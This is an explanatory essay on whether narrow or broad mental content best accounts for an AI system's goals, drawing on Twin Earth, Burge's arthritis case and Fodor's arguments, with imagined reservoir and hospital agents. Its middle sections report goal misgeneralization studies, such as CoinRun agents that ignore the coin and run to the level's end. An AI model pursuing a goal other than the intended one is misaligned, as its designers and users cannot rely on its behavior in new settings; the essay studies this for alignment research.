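# Narrow content theories as accounts of an AI system's goals

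## Narrow and broad content, and what a theory of an AI's goals must explain

Narrow content is meaning, if there is any, that depends only on what is inside the person, animal or machine that has it. Philosophers of mind introduced the term after two thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, published in the 1970s, persuaded many of them that a person's surroundings help determine what that person is thinking about.

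Engineers can inspect every number inside a neural network, and some AI safety researchers hope that this will reveal the network's goals. Inspection could in principle be enough if the content of a goal depends only on what is inside the network. But if the content also depends on the network's surroundings, two internally identical networks might have different goals, and inspection alone could not reveal the difference.

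The content of a state is what the state represents. A belief that water is liquid at room temperature has that as its content, and the belief is true if the world is that way. The content of a goal is the state of affairs it aims at. A goal state is an internal state that steers a system's choices toward some outcome, whether or not the system has a mind. A goal state is different from its content, though the two are easy to confuse. A researcher might find the pattern of activity that steers a network's choices, switch it on and off, and still be unsure exactly which outcome it represents.

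The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content completely determined by an individual's intrinsic properties, which do not depend on its environment. A penny's shape is intrinsic but its being in someone's pocket is not, since an exact duplicate would have the same shape but could be anywhere. Any exact internal duplicate of a system therefore shares its narrow content, whatever the duplicate's environment. Broad content, which many authors call "wide" content, depends partly on the system's physical or social environment or its history. Some philosophers identify narrow content with conceptual role, which is the part a representation plays in inference, decision and the use of evidence.

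### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its people even speak English. But the liquid they call "water" has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can distinguish it from water. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, falls as rain, and fills the lakes and seas.

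Putnam then considers the year 1750, when neither planet has the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth. Putnam supposes the two men are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Even so, he argues, Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ.

Putnam argues that the word "water" already picked out H2O before anyone had heard of H2O, because of how people explain such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", and anything else then counts as water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass, provided that the glass holds what speakers ordinarily call water. It may take a great deal of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. An English speaker in 1750 who came across XYZ would have called it "water" and been mistaken. A speaker in 1850 would have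 known that XYZ wasn't water, even though the meaning of the word need not have changed in between.

The argument works only if water is a single kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if some of the stuff in Earth's lakes had been XYZ all along, "water" would have covered both liquids and the two men's words would have had the same reference. It also matters where each man acquired his word. If a spaceship swapped the Oscars overnight, Oscar would still be thinking about H2O and would misidentify the XYZ in his new glass. Broad content therefore depends on the environment and history in which someone acquired a representation and now uses it.

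The water case is well known to be flawed, because human bodies are mostly water and so a man from a planet without any cannot be Oscar's exact duplicate. Putnam had other cases that avoid this problem. In one, Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, and the names "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are swapped there. Ordinary speakers could not tell the two metals apart, though any metallurgist could, and yet their word "aluminum" applies to a different metal on each planet. Putnam also said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms.

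Putnam meant these cases to show that a speaker's psychological state does not determine what the speaker's words apply to: "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Colin McGinn and Burge soon extended this claim from words to thoughts. Twin Oscar has never seen water or talked about it, so it is hard to see how he could have beliefs about it. If he has none, then he and Oscar have beliefs with different contents even though they are internally identical.

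### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, left the physical world alone and changed only how other people talk. His case has three steps.

It begins with a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. He tells his doctor, who replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

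Burge then imagines the same man living a physically identical life from birth until he speaks to the doctor. He has the same diseases and pains, and he hears and utters the same word forms at the same times. The only difference is that physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen in his community also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

The last step is to interpret the second situation. Nobody there uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and the man has no other word for it, so he could hardly have acquired the concept. He therefore does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

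Burge concludes that the contents of a person's attitudes can differ while everything inside the person stays the same, and that the difference here comes from the social environment. It arises because people let others, usually experts, settle what their own concepts apply to. The man's readiness to accept correction is some evidence that he had arthritis in mind all along. Burge gave parallel examples about sofas and contracts, so the argument, if it works, applies well beyond the natural kinds that concerned Putnam. McKinsey denies that the examples establish anything so general. The argument's scope matters a good deal for AI because the concepts people use to frame goals for machines, such as consent, harm or honesty, seem more like the concept of a contract than the concept of water.

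A reviewer of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Putnam's slogan that meanings aren't in the head misleading. On Burge's view, meanings are in the head, but external reality helps to determine which meanings they are. If the same is true of a machine, a goal state could be wholly inside the system while its content depends partly on things outside.

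### Three responses

Some philosophers, including Burge, Robert Stalnaker and Robert A. Wilson, hold that all or nearly all content is broad. They doubt that narrow content is of much use for anything.

At the other extreme, Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal deny that the thought experiments show any content to be broad. Segal points to concepts of kinds that do not exist, such as ghosts and phlogiston. No real kind in the environment can contribute to the content of these concepts, yet people reason with them and act on them. If reasoning and action work the same way whether or not the kind exists, perhaps the content of the concept of water does not depend on the environment either. As for arthritis, Segal finds it odd to credit the concept to someone who thinks that a thigh can have it. On his view, the man has some other concept, one for which English has no word, and wrongly attaches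 it to the word "arthritis". Bach adds that the man's strange inferences are evidence that his notion is different. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Burge partly agrees, since he accepts that a person who incompletely understands a notion also has some other content that more or less captures that understanding.

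The dispute rests heavily on judgments about imaginary cases, and these are less firm than they sometimes appear in the literature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people gave differing answers when experimental philosophers presented them with such cases.

An intermediate view holds that many states have both kinds of content. Its defenders grant that Putnam and Burge are right about ordinary content but argue that psychology needs narrow content as well. Everyday descriptions of what people think don't specify narrow content, so these defenders have to explain what it is. Three such accounts are Fodor's function from contexts to broad contents, theories of conceptual role, and Loar's psychological content, all of which are primarily about human minds.

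### Goals without minds

Such theories apply to an AI system only if it has goals in some sense. Whether language models have real beliefs and desires is disputed, and Goldstein and Levinstein examine the question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) avoids the dispute by proposing generalized propositional attitudes, which help explain what a system does in a similar way but do not require a mind. His simplest case is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

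A theory of an AI's goals must account for both attitude and content. A system that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, though the content is the same. Knowing which concepts are active is also not enough, because a network in which *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing either *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

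Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, reaches a similar position by considering safety. A superintelligent system that behaves as though it valued paperclips above everything else is equally dangerous whether or not philosophers would say it has genuine values. He settles for a functional sense of "value", which depends on how a system's inputs, internal processing and outputs fit together. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) has a looser standard, on which AI systems are agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. Unlike this "as if" reading of behavior, attributing a goal state to a system requires a particular state inside it, and some researchers doubt that such states exist.

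Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are among the doubters. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained separate classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not directly encode their goals, but I don't put much weight on this result.

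The networks sorted points into two classes and chose no actions, so "goal" is a generous word for what they had. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the fault may lie with the classifiers. Still, the result means that a goal state has to be established for each system, and the two examples that follow stipulate one.

### A reservoir agent and a hospital assistant

The reservoir agent is an imaginary control system that manages a town's storage tanks. Its sensors measure density, conductivity and clarity, and an internal state makes it open valves until the tanks are full of what the sensors register as water. Suppose engineers train a second agent from the same code and starting weights at another site, where the pipes carry XYZ. If the two agents' sensor readings are identical, training produces the same weights. This is a Twin Earth case without the flaw in Putnam's, since neither agent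 is made of water.

An engineer can duplicate a network exactly by copying a file, whereas exact duplicates of people are fictional. Copying also raises a separate puzzle about history, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses using Swampman, an imaginary being physically identical to an ordinary person but without that person's past. On theories that ground content in evolutionary history, Swampman's states represent nothing, at least at first. Artificial systems have no evolutionary history either, so a historical theory can cover them only if it lets training or design take the place of evolution.

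The other example is a language-model assistant that books procedures and drafts orders in a hospital. It expresses one of its goals as "act only with the patient's consent", and this goal state makes it halt when it finds no record of agreement. Suppose it treats a signed admission form as consent to every procedure during the stay, but the hospital's doctors and lawyers do not. An assistant with the same training text and weights would be making no mistake in a community whose experts do use "consent" that loosely. Burge's reasoning suggests that the two assistants have goals with different contents. But the patient in Burge's example deferred to his doctor, and it is an open question whether anything in a language model amounts to deference.

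### Four requirements

An alignment claim is a claim that a system's goals are the ones people intended it to have, or are at least compatible with them. To support such a claim, a theory of goal content must predict behavior in new situations, determine when a goal has survived learning, allow comparison with human goals, and supply success conditions, the outcomes that would count as achieving the goal.

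We ascribe goals to a system in order to predict what it will do. Chalmers relies on the principle that a system that desires something will act in ways it believes will bring that thing about, and he thinks this is part of what it is to believe and desire. But past behavior fits many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants that piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or just have it for later. Every tank the reservoir agent has filled so far fits the goal of filling tanks with H2O, the goal of filling them with whatever produces certain readings, and the goal of keeping a gauge at "full". These goals can lead to different behavior when someone pipes in a new liquid or the gauge sticks, which is when the town needs a prediction.

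Suppose the hospital retrains its assistant on cases with sedated patients, and the assistant stops accepting forms signed under sedation. It may have learned more about consent, or it may have acquired a new goal under the old name. Petersen describes an old argument that no system can learn a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. A system needs some further standard to adjust a goal in light of success or failure, and that standard is then its real final goal. Nick Bostrom's reply, which Petersen discusses, is that learning changes only the system's beliefs about its goal. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. As the machine learns, it revises its guesses about what the envelope says while keeping the same goal. The reply assumes that the goal's content stays fixed while beliefs about it change, and a theory of content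 has to explain how that is possible.

Comparing an AI's goals with a person's matters because the usual aim of alignment, as Petersen describes it, is for a machine to share human values. A nurse may, like the assistant, act only with the patient's consent. But the nurse learned about consent on the wards, the assistant learned about it from text, and they have very little in common internally. The duplication test guarantees the same narrow content only for exact duplicates, so a theory of narrow content needs a further standard of sameness, or at least of similarity, before it can support the claim that the nurse and the assistant have the same goal.

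That leaves success conditions, which stand to a goal as truth conditions stand to a belief. If the reservoir agent's tanks are full of XYZ and every reading is normal, has it achieved its goal? Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and they conclude that the environment partly defines a goal. Someone who thinks all content is narrow could answer that the mouse's goal is something yellow, which in this maze happens to be cheese. As long as everything yellow is cheese, the same outcomes satisfy both descriptions of the goal. A yellow sponge would satisfy only the narrow one, and the two descriptions differ in the same way over a town whose tanks are full of a liquid nobody has tested for drinking.

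## The argument that predicting behavior needs only narrow content

The two identical reservoir agents open the same valves at the same moments, although one is filling its tanks with H2O and the other with XYZ. Someone who only wants to predict what either agent will do can apparently ignore which liquid it is using. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Stephen Stich and Jerry Fodor made a similar point about people, and Fodor based an influential argument for narrow content on it.

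### Autonomy and methodological solipsism

In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, written around 1990 and reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) restates a principle of psychological autonomy that he first proposed in 1978. It holds that psychologists should explain behavior only by states that supervene on the organism's current, internal, physical state. One kind of state supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. Exact duplicates must therefore share every state that a psychologist cites to explain their behavior.

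Ordinary beliefs fail this condition. When Stich's duplicate on a distant planet says "Eisenhower played golf", the belief is about a different statesman, and its truth depends on what that man did. Stich concluded that a scientific psychology should do without the everyday notions of belief and desire.

The word "current" in the principle excludes a system's past as well as its surroundings. If one network reached its weights through months of training and an engineer copied those weights into another, the principle requires the same psychological explanation for both. Stich originally thought the principle too obvious to need much support. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) mention in a footnote to *Staving Off Catastrophe* that Stich no longer finds it obvious and is not even sure it is true.

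Fodor defended a similar restriction on different grounds in 1980, under the name "methodological solipsism". He thought of mental processes as computations, which operate on symbols by their form. A program that sorts names runs in the same way whether or not the names belong to anyone. If thinking works like that, mental processes have no access to the truth or reference of the representations they operate on, and a psychologist can study them as if nothing existed outside the thinker. Because this is a research strategy, it doesn't commit anyone to the view that nothing outside the thinker exists.

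But Fodor did not want to give up belief and desire. He wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". He therefore needed a kind of content that would satisfy the restriction.

### The three premises

His book *Psychosemantics* (1987) argues that there must be such a kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's outline, the argument has three premises:

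1. Mental states causally explain behavior by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers are intrinsic to it, so duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Broad content is not intrinsic, so duplicates can differ in it.

If all three are true, the content that explains behavior must be content that duplicates share, which is to say narrow content.

The first premise is common sense when applied to people. A man goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is one in the fridge, and what he wants and thinks seems to affect where he goes. The premise is less secure for machines, because an engineer can trace a valve command back through the reservoir agent's activations without mentioning what they represent. Chalmers's principle that systems act to satisfy their desires links goals to behavior, but it doesn't follow that the content of a goal state causes anything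 beyond what the state itself causes.

One of the two supports for Fodor's second premise is that causation is local. The liquid in the tanks can affect the agent's commands only by changing something inside the agent, for instance through a sensor. If another liquid would have produced the same readings, the agent would have issued the same commands.

The argument's other support is a test for comparing causal powers. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth can't move, but that doesn't make the astronaut stronger. To find out who is stronger, we have to compare them in the same place. Suppose that Oscar says "Bring water!" and gets H2O, while Twin Oscar says it and gets XYZ. If Oscar made his request on Twin Earth, he would get XYZ too, so by this cross-context test the two desires have the same causal powers.

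Burge objected to both supports. He accepted that causes act locally but denied that this tells scientists how to classify them. He also argued that scientists usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. For example, a biologist could reasonably treat a heart and a physically similar organ whose function is to pump waste as different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other.

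Burge seems to be right about biology. A biologist needs to know what the organ normally pumps to understand why an animal has it or to tell when it is malfunctioning. But a surgeon who wants to know what the waste pump will do in a patient's chest needs to know about its valves and muscle. Burge's example supports broad classification for some purposes, but apparently not for predicting how a thing will behave in an abnormal setting, which is what people most want to predict about an AI system.

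He also appealed to scientific practice, arguing that David Marr's well-known psychological theory of vision does not follow Fodor's kind of restriction. Gabriel Segal and Frances Egan dispute his reading of Marr.

The third premise is true almost by definition. But the argument also requires that differences in broad content make no relevant difference to causal powers, and whether they do depends on how one describes behavior. In an example from Jones and colleagues, both Oscars answer a question about boiling points by saying "Water boils at 100°C." If XYZ boils at 101°C, Oscar has said something true and Twin Oscar something false. Described this way, their beliefs have had different effects.

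Fodor replied that this argument would also imply that the twins' brain states differ in causal powers, which he thought grotesque. Jones and colleagues answer that even if a brain state caused Oscar to utter a sentence, and the sentence was true, it is far from obvious that the brain state caused him to say something true. Without that step, the implication Fodor objects to doesn't follow. They don't summarize Fodor's second reply because they don't understand it, and they report that Fodor was not always quite sure how it was supposed to work either.

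### Planets, coin tosses and jade

By 1991 Fodor had conceded that the cross-context test wasn't enough, because Oscar's request is for water wherever he makes it, while Twin Oscar's is always for the other liquid. Fodor also accepted that some relational properties affect causal powers. Being a planet depends on what a body orbits, and astronomers rightly use this property in explanations. Being part of a universe in which a certain coin toss came up heads is also relational, but it explains nothing about a rock or a person. Fodor needed a way to show that broad content is like the coin-toss property in this respect.

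Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, reconstructs Fodor's criterion for causal power. When two causes differ in some property and this makes their effects differ, the difference between the causes counts as a difference in causal power only if its connection with the difference in effects is not a conceptual truth. If thinking about topology gives people headaches, for example, that is a contingent fact. But if two thoughts differ only in that one is about water and the other about XYZ, it is a conceptual truth that the first leads to drilling for water where the second leads to drilling for XYZ. By this criterion, then, a difference in broad content is not a difference in causal power.

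Baker's counterexample uses the word "jade", which in English covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagines another community where the word covers only jadeite. Two physical duplicates, one from each community, appear on identical quiz shows. Neither knows that there are two minerals. The host shows each of them a piece of nephrite, and each replies "The stone is jade." The English speaker is correct and retires on the prize, while the duplicate is wrong and goes back to a dreary job.

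The duplicates' beliefs differed in broad content, which helps explain why one of them won. But there is no conceptual connection between a belief's truth conditions and winning a prize, because in most settings the same answer wins nothing. So broad content passes the test Fodor designed to exclude it. Baker also argues that any reading of the cross-context test strict enough to exclude broad content would exclude relational properties in general, including being a planet. She claims only that Fodor's metaphysics gives psychologists no reason to avoid broad content, not that they must use it.

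The counterexample works against Fodor's criterion, but both contestants made the same sound. Their results differed because the two hosts who heard it had different rules about the word. Someone who could predict the sound and knew each host's rules could have predicted who would win without assigning either contestant a belief.

The causal argument still has defenders, including Gaukroger, who renewed it in 2017 and replied to its critics. Fodor once defended it too, but by the mid-1990s he had given up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

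### Outputs and outcomes

Baker's quiz show combines two things one might want to predict about an agent. The agent's outputs are the signals it sends, such as sounds, words or valve commands, and the outcomes are what happens in the world as a result.

An engineer needs the reservoir agent's weights and sensor readings to predict its outputs. Suppose the pipes at the first site start to carry XYZ. If XYZ produces the same readings as water, the agent will send the same commands, and the engineer can predict this without knowing what is in the pipes. The environment matters over longer periods because it supplies the readings. If XYZ slowly corroded the conductivity sensor, the readings would drift and the commands would change. The engineer would still need to know only the new readings, not the chemistry that produced them.

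The town mainly cares whether the tanks will hold something people can drink. No amount of information about the agent's internal states will settle that, so someone has to test the liquid.

Predicting outcomes still doesn't require broad content. Once the engineer knows which valves will open and what is in the pipes, she can predict what will happen in the tanks, whether the agent's goal represents H2O or anything watery. She can use the relevant facts about the environment directly, without treating them as part of the goal's content. As an argument about prediction, Fodor's is therefore stronger for machines than its philosophical difficulties suggest. It shows that broad content is unnecessary, but not whether any content is necessary.

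### The agent that ran past the coin

One early experiment has become the standard example of an agent whose behavior in a new setting surprised engineers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to increase the rewards its actions earn, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Training covered 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

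The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Surprisingly, they greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

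"Goal" here is a description of behavior. To make it precise, Langosco and colleagues asked whether a path τ looks more like the work of an agent pursuing some reward or of a device following a fixed rule. If η(R) is the prior probability of each possible reward function R, the probability of the path on the agent hypothesis is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R).

They computed a similar sum over fixed rules for the device hypothesis. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new environment but its paths are more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. In a small grid world, a path that headed efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path that mostly wandered had a 0.0674 probability. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

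The definition does not concern the network's interior, but whether a behavior counts as "misgeneralization" depends on what the designers wanted. In a related maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice is a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, but the agent's movements are the same in either case.

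Later researchers repeated the CoinRun result and found ways to reduce the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%, so the score alone can be misleading. The paper also describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any rewards there, and would turn back for a coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses a more direct check, putting the coin immediately in front of the agent. The original agent carries on to the end of the level, so by that paper's definition of intention, it did not intend to get the coin.

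More varied training does not always prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found it in grid worlds even with domain randomization, a standard method that trains an agent on randomly varied environments. Methods that choose training environments by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best it could have earned, were more robust, but not completely.

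In one sense, a description of the CoinRun network's interior would obviously have predicted the result, since anyone with the weights could have fed the network images of levels with the coin moved and read off its commands. But that repeats the experiment, and it helps only someone who already suspects that the coin's position matters. The useful question is whether a researcher could have looked inside the network beforehand and seen that the agent was heading for the right-hand side.

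That researcher might well have been wrong. The system had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming and guided the actor's training. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. These values suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall, but its behavior didn't fit that goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic's internal state looked like a goal, but it didn't direct the agent's moves.

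Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely at the internals of a related agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels whose activity tracked the location of the cheese. When they replaced that activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

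This is good evidence of a goal state, but weaker evidence that describing the agent's internals would have given advance warning. Mini and colleagues already knew that the agent sometimes ignored the cheese. Someone who had found the eleven channels before seeing that behavior could easily have said that the agent's goal was the cheese and been wrong in many mazes. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more effectively than editing the channels did, so part of the mechanism remained unidentified.

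A researcher can also predict goals from training history, without examining the network's internals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. Their model used only the sequence of training tasks to predict which objects an agent would later prefer. After fitting it to agents trained in one stage, they could predict the preferences of agents trained in two, in part because values learned in the first stage persisted through the second.

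Predicting these agents' behavior from their training history is consistent with Stich's principle, because that history affects what they do only through the weights it left behind. A copy of the weights with no training history would make the same choices. Training history is evidence about the internal state, and is often more convenient to use than the state itself. Brown and Young's evidence is limited, since they used one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once.

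### Syntax instead of content

Stich replies that if psychologists should classify states by their causal powers, as Fodor holds, then they don't need content. On the computational picture of the mind that Fodor championed, each cognitive state is a brain state with a syntactic form, much as a written sentence has a grammatical form, and the mechanisms of thought respond only to that form. A full account of the forms and of how the mechanisms transform them would therefore explain everything the states cause. According to Stich, a state has its syntactic form because of how it interacts causally with other states in the system, so the form can't be found by examining the state by itself.

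Fodor knew how close the two positions were. He described himself as "prepared to give Stich everything except what he wants". Stich wants to leave content out, and his main complaint about narrow content is that it is too coarse. If psychologists classified states by it, they could not state many generalizations about behavior.

Stich's definition of these classes suggests why. The class for "water is wet" contains the state of everyone who believes that water is wet, along with the corresponding states of all their physical duplicates. It therefore includes the states of both a chemist and a small child, who would draw very different conclusions from the belief. Similarly, two AI hospital assistants might both have the goal of acting only with the patient's consent, but one halts when a patient doesn't answer and the other asks again. The content they share isn't enough to tell them apart,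 but a more detailed description of their internal states would be.

Stich had the symbol-processing psychology of the 1970s and early 1980s in mind, and he warns that neither his account nor Fodor's fits comfortably with connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. The sentence-like forms he describes may not exist in a language model. His challenge still applies, because an AI system's weights and code are already a complete internal description, which psychologists have never had for people. Given a prompt, an engineer can use them to compute the probability of every possible next word. Since narrow content depends only on the system's interior, the engineer could in principle compute, without it, any output it could be used to predict.

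Chalmers concedes much of this. He says an algorithmic explanation of an AI system will often predict better than one in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals. But it may be too complex for people to follow, it doesn't show why the system acted, and it may miss generalizations. Missing generalizations seems to matter most for prediction. If the hospital retrains its assistant, almost every weight may change slightly, and an exact description of the old weights no longer fits the assistant. "It halts when it has no record of consent" may be true of both versions, and of other assistants with quite different architectures.

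Brown and Young's agents provide a rough measure of what such a summary gains and loses. For each agent, Brown and Young gave each of 24 objects a single score and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs, out of 276 possible pairs in total. So 24 numbers, which can naturally be read as how much an agent values each object, captured most of the pattern in the choices of a network with 4.8 million parameters. A fuller description of the network might have avoided the errors in the other 10% of held-out pairs.

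The loss from the simplest description was greater for the cheese-seeking agent. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose, the prediction that it would always reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues raised the figure to 82.4% by taking account of three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the junction. The improved description still attributes goals to the agent, but it includes more than one goal and a tendency for being near the cheese to activate one of them. So a more complex ascription of goals can recover part of the detail that a simple one discards.

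Chalmers also suggests that researchers who accept that ordinary content is broad could either supply environmental facts along with the computational ones or restrict themselves to narrow content. If they supply environmental facts, it may be unclear which ones are relevant, and some may be unknown. He thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes of interpretability, the attempt to explain what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand. Researchers could often replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose little explanatory power.

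This seems right for the reservoir agent's outputs. The description "it opens valves until the tanks are full of the clear liquid around here" predicts the same commands at both sites, and is much easier to use than a file of weights. But the engineer can't use either this description or the broad one, "it fills the tanks with water", to predict what the agent will do if the gauge sticks at "full" while the tanks are empty. To find that out, the engineer has to test the agent with a stuck gauge or trace how the gauge reading affects the valves.

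## Fodor's proposal of a function from contexts to broad contents

Even if Fodor's argument about causal powers works, it shows only that duplicates share some kind of content, not what that content is. The shared content can't be that H2O is wet or that XYZ is wet, since Oscar and Twin Oscar don't share either thought. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor therefore described it indirectly, by what it does.

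Something about the relation between Twin Oscar and his planet makes his thoughts concern XYZ. Fodor called this "condition C", for context, and said that such conditions anchor a thought. His considered view was that a narrow content is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that pairs each context with exactly one broad content. Stich explains that narrow content can also be pictured as what remains of a thought's broad content once the anchoring conditions are subtracted, but Fodor warned against taking this picture literally.

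If n is the narrow content of a state and c is a context, then n(c) is the broad content the state has when it is anchored in c. For the thought that both Oscars express by saying "Water is wet",

n(Earth) = that H2O is wet

n(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet.

Two states have the same narrow content only if their functions agree, so that n₁(c) = n₂(c) for every context c. Fodor thought the Oscars clearly meet this condition. He reasoned that because they are neurologically identical, Oscar's thought would, short of a miracle, be about XYZ in Twin Oscar's context.

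Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, writes the function as a set of ordered pairs, each consisting of a context and the content the state would have there. He calls it a partial function, meaning that it may return no content for some contexts.

### The comparison with "I"

Philosophers already had a similar account of words like "I". In an example from Carruthers, two people each think "I am cold". Their thoughts differ because they are about different people, but both people follow the same rule, that "I" refers to whoever is using it. The philosopher David Kaplan called such a rule the word's character, and Voltolini (1997), in *Is Narrow Content the Same As Content of Narrow State Types Opaquely Taxonomized?*, notes that Fodor's function resembles it. On this view, "water" is a little like "I" because one rule gives different results on the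 two planets.

The comparison is imperfect, because "I" changes its reference as soon as someone else speaks, whereas Oscar's "water" still refers to H2O after he lands on Twin Earth. Stephen White had allowed for this in 1982, five years before Fodor's book, by distinguishing the context of acquisition, where a thinker acquired a representation, from the context of occurrence, where the thinker is using it now. White's "partial character" p takes a context of acquisition a and returns a second function, which takes a context of occurrence o and returns a broad content, p(a)(o). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a single context c includes both the thinker's history and present surroundings, White's two steps reduce to Fodor's one, and n(c) = p(c)(c).

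White's version is easier to apply to AI systems because training and deployment often happen in different places. Suppose the reservoir agent's goal is that *these tanks* be full of water, where "these tanks" means the tanks it currently controls. The context of acquisition then determines which liquid the goal is about, and the context of occurrence determines which tanks. If the town trains the agent on H2O and installs it at another site, its goal is that the tanks at the new site be full of H2O.

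### The reservoir agent in three contexts

The table gives the function's values for three possible training histories. The sensor readings and the resulting weights are the same in all three.

| Liquid in the pipes during training | Goal that the function returns |
| --- | --- |
| H2O only | The tanks are full of H2O |
| XYZ only | The tanks are full of XYZ |
| Sometimes H2O, sometimes XYZ | The tanks are full of H2O, XYZ or a mixture |

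The third row follows what most philosophers would say about the word "water" if Earth's lakes had held both liquids all along. But if only one delivery in ten thousand had been XYZ, it would be more natural to say that the agent's goal was H2O and that it had once filled a tank with the wrong liquid. The function's value changes somewhere between that case and an even split, but Fodor's proposal doesn't determine where.

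The context has to include every fact that could change the content of the goal without changing the weights. One such fact is which liquid was in the training pipes. The designers' purposes may be another, on theories that let design take the place of evolution. It also matters whether there was any liquid at all, since engineers often train control systems in simulators. If the reservoir agent had learned entirely from simulated readings, its goal might be about the liquid the programmers were modeling or about states of the simulator, or the function might return no content for that history.

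For the hospital assistant, the context includes how people used the word "consent". But a language model learns from what doctors and lawyers write, so if a community's experts used the word more loosely, much of the training text would probably differ, and so would the weights. A twin case therefore requires experts whose usage differs in ways that never appear in the text. Such cases are conceivable but probably harder to find than Burge's example suggests, since his patient had never read a medical dictionary.

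Stich doubts that the notion of a context is clear enough to use. He asks whether being in the context of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would require him to have her disabilities or her biography. The question is easier for a neural network, because engineers can treat the weights and code as the agent and everything else as its context. They still have to decide whether sensors count as part of the agent, but they can choose either option and state their choice.

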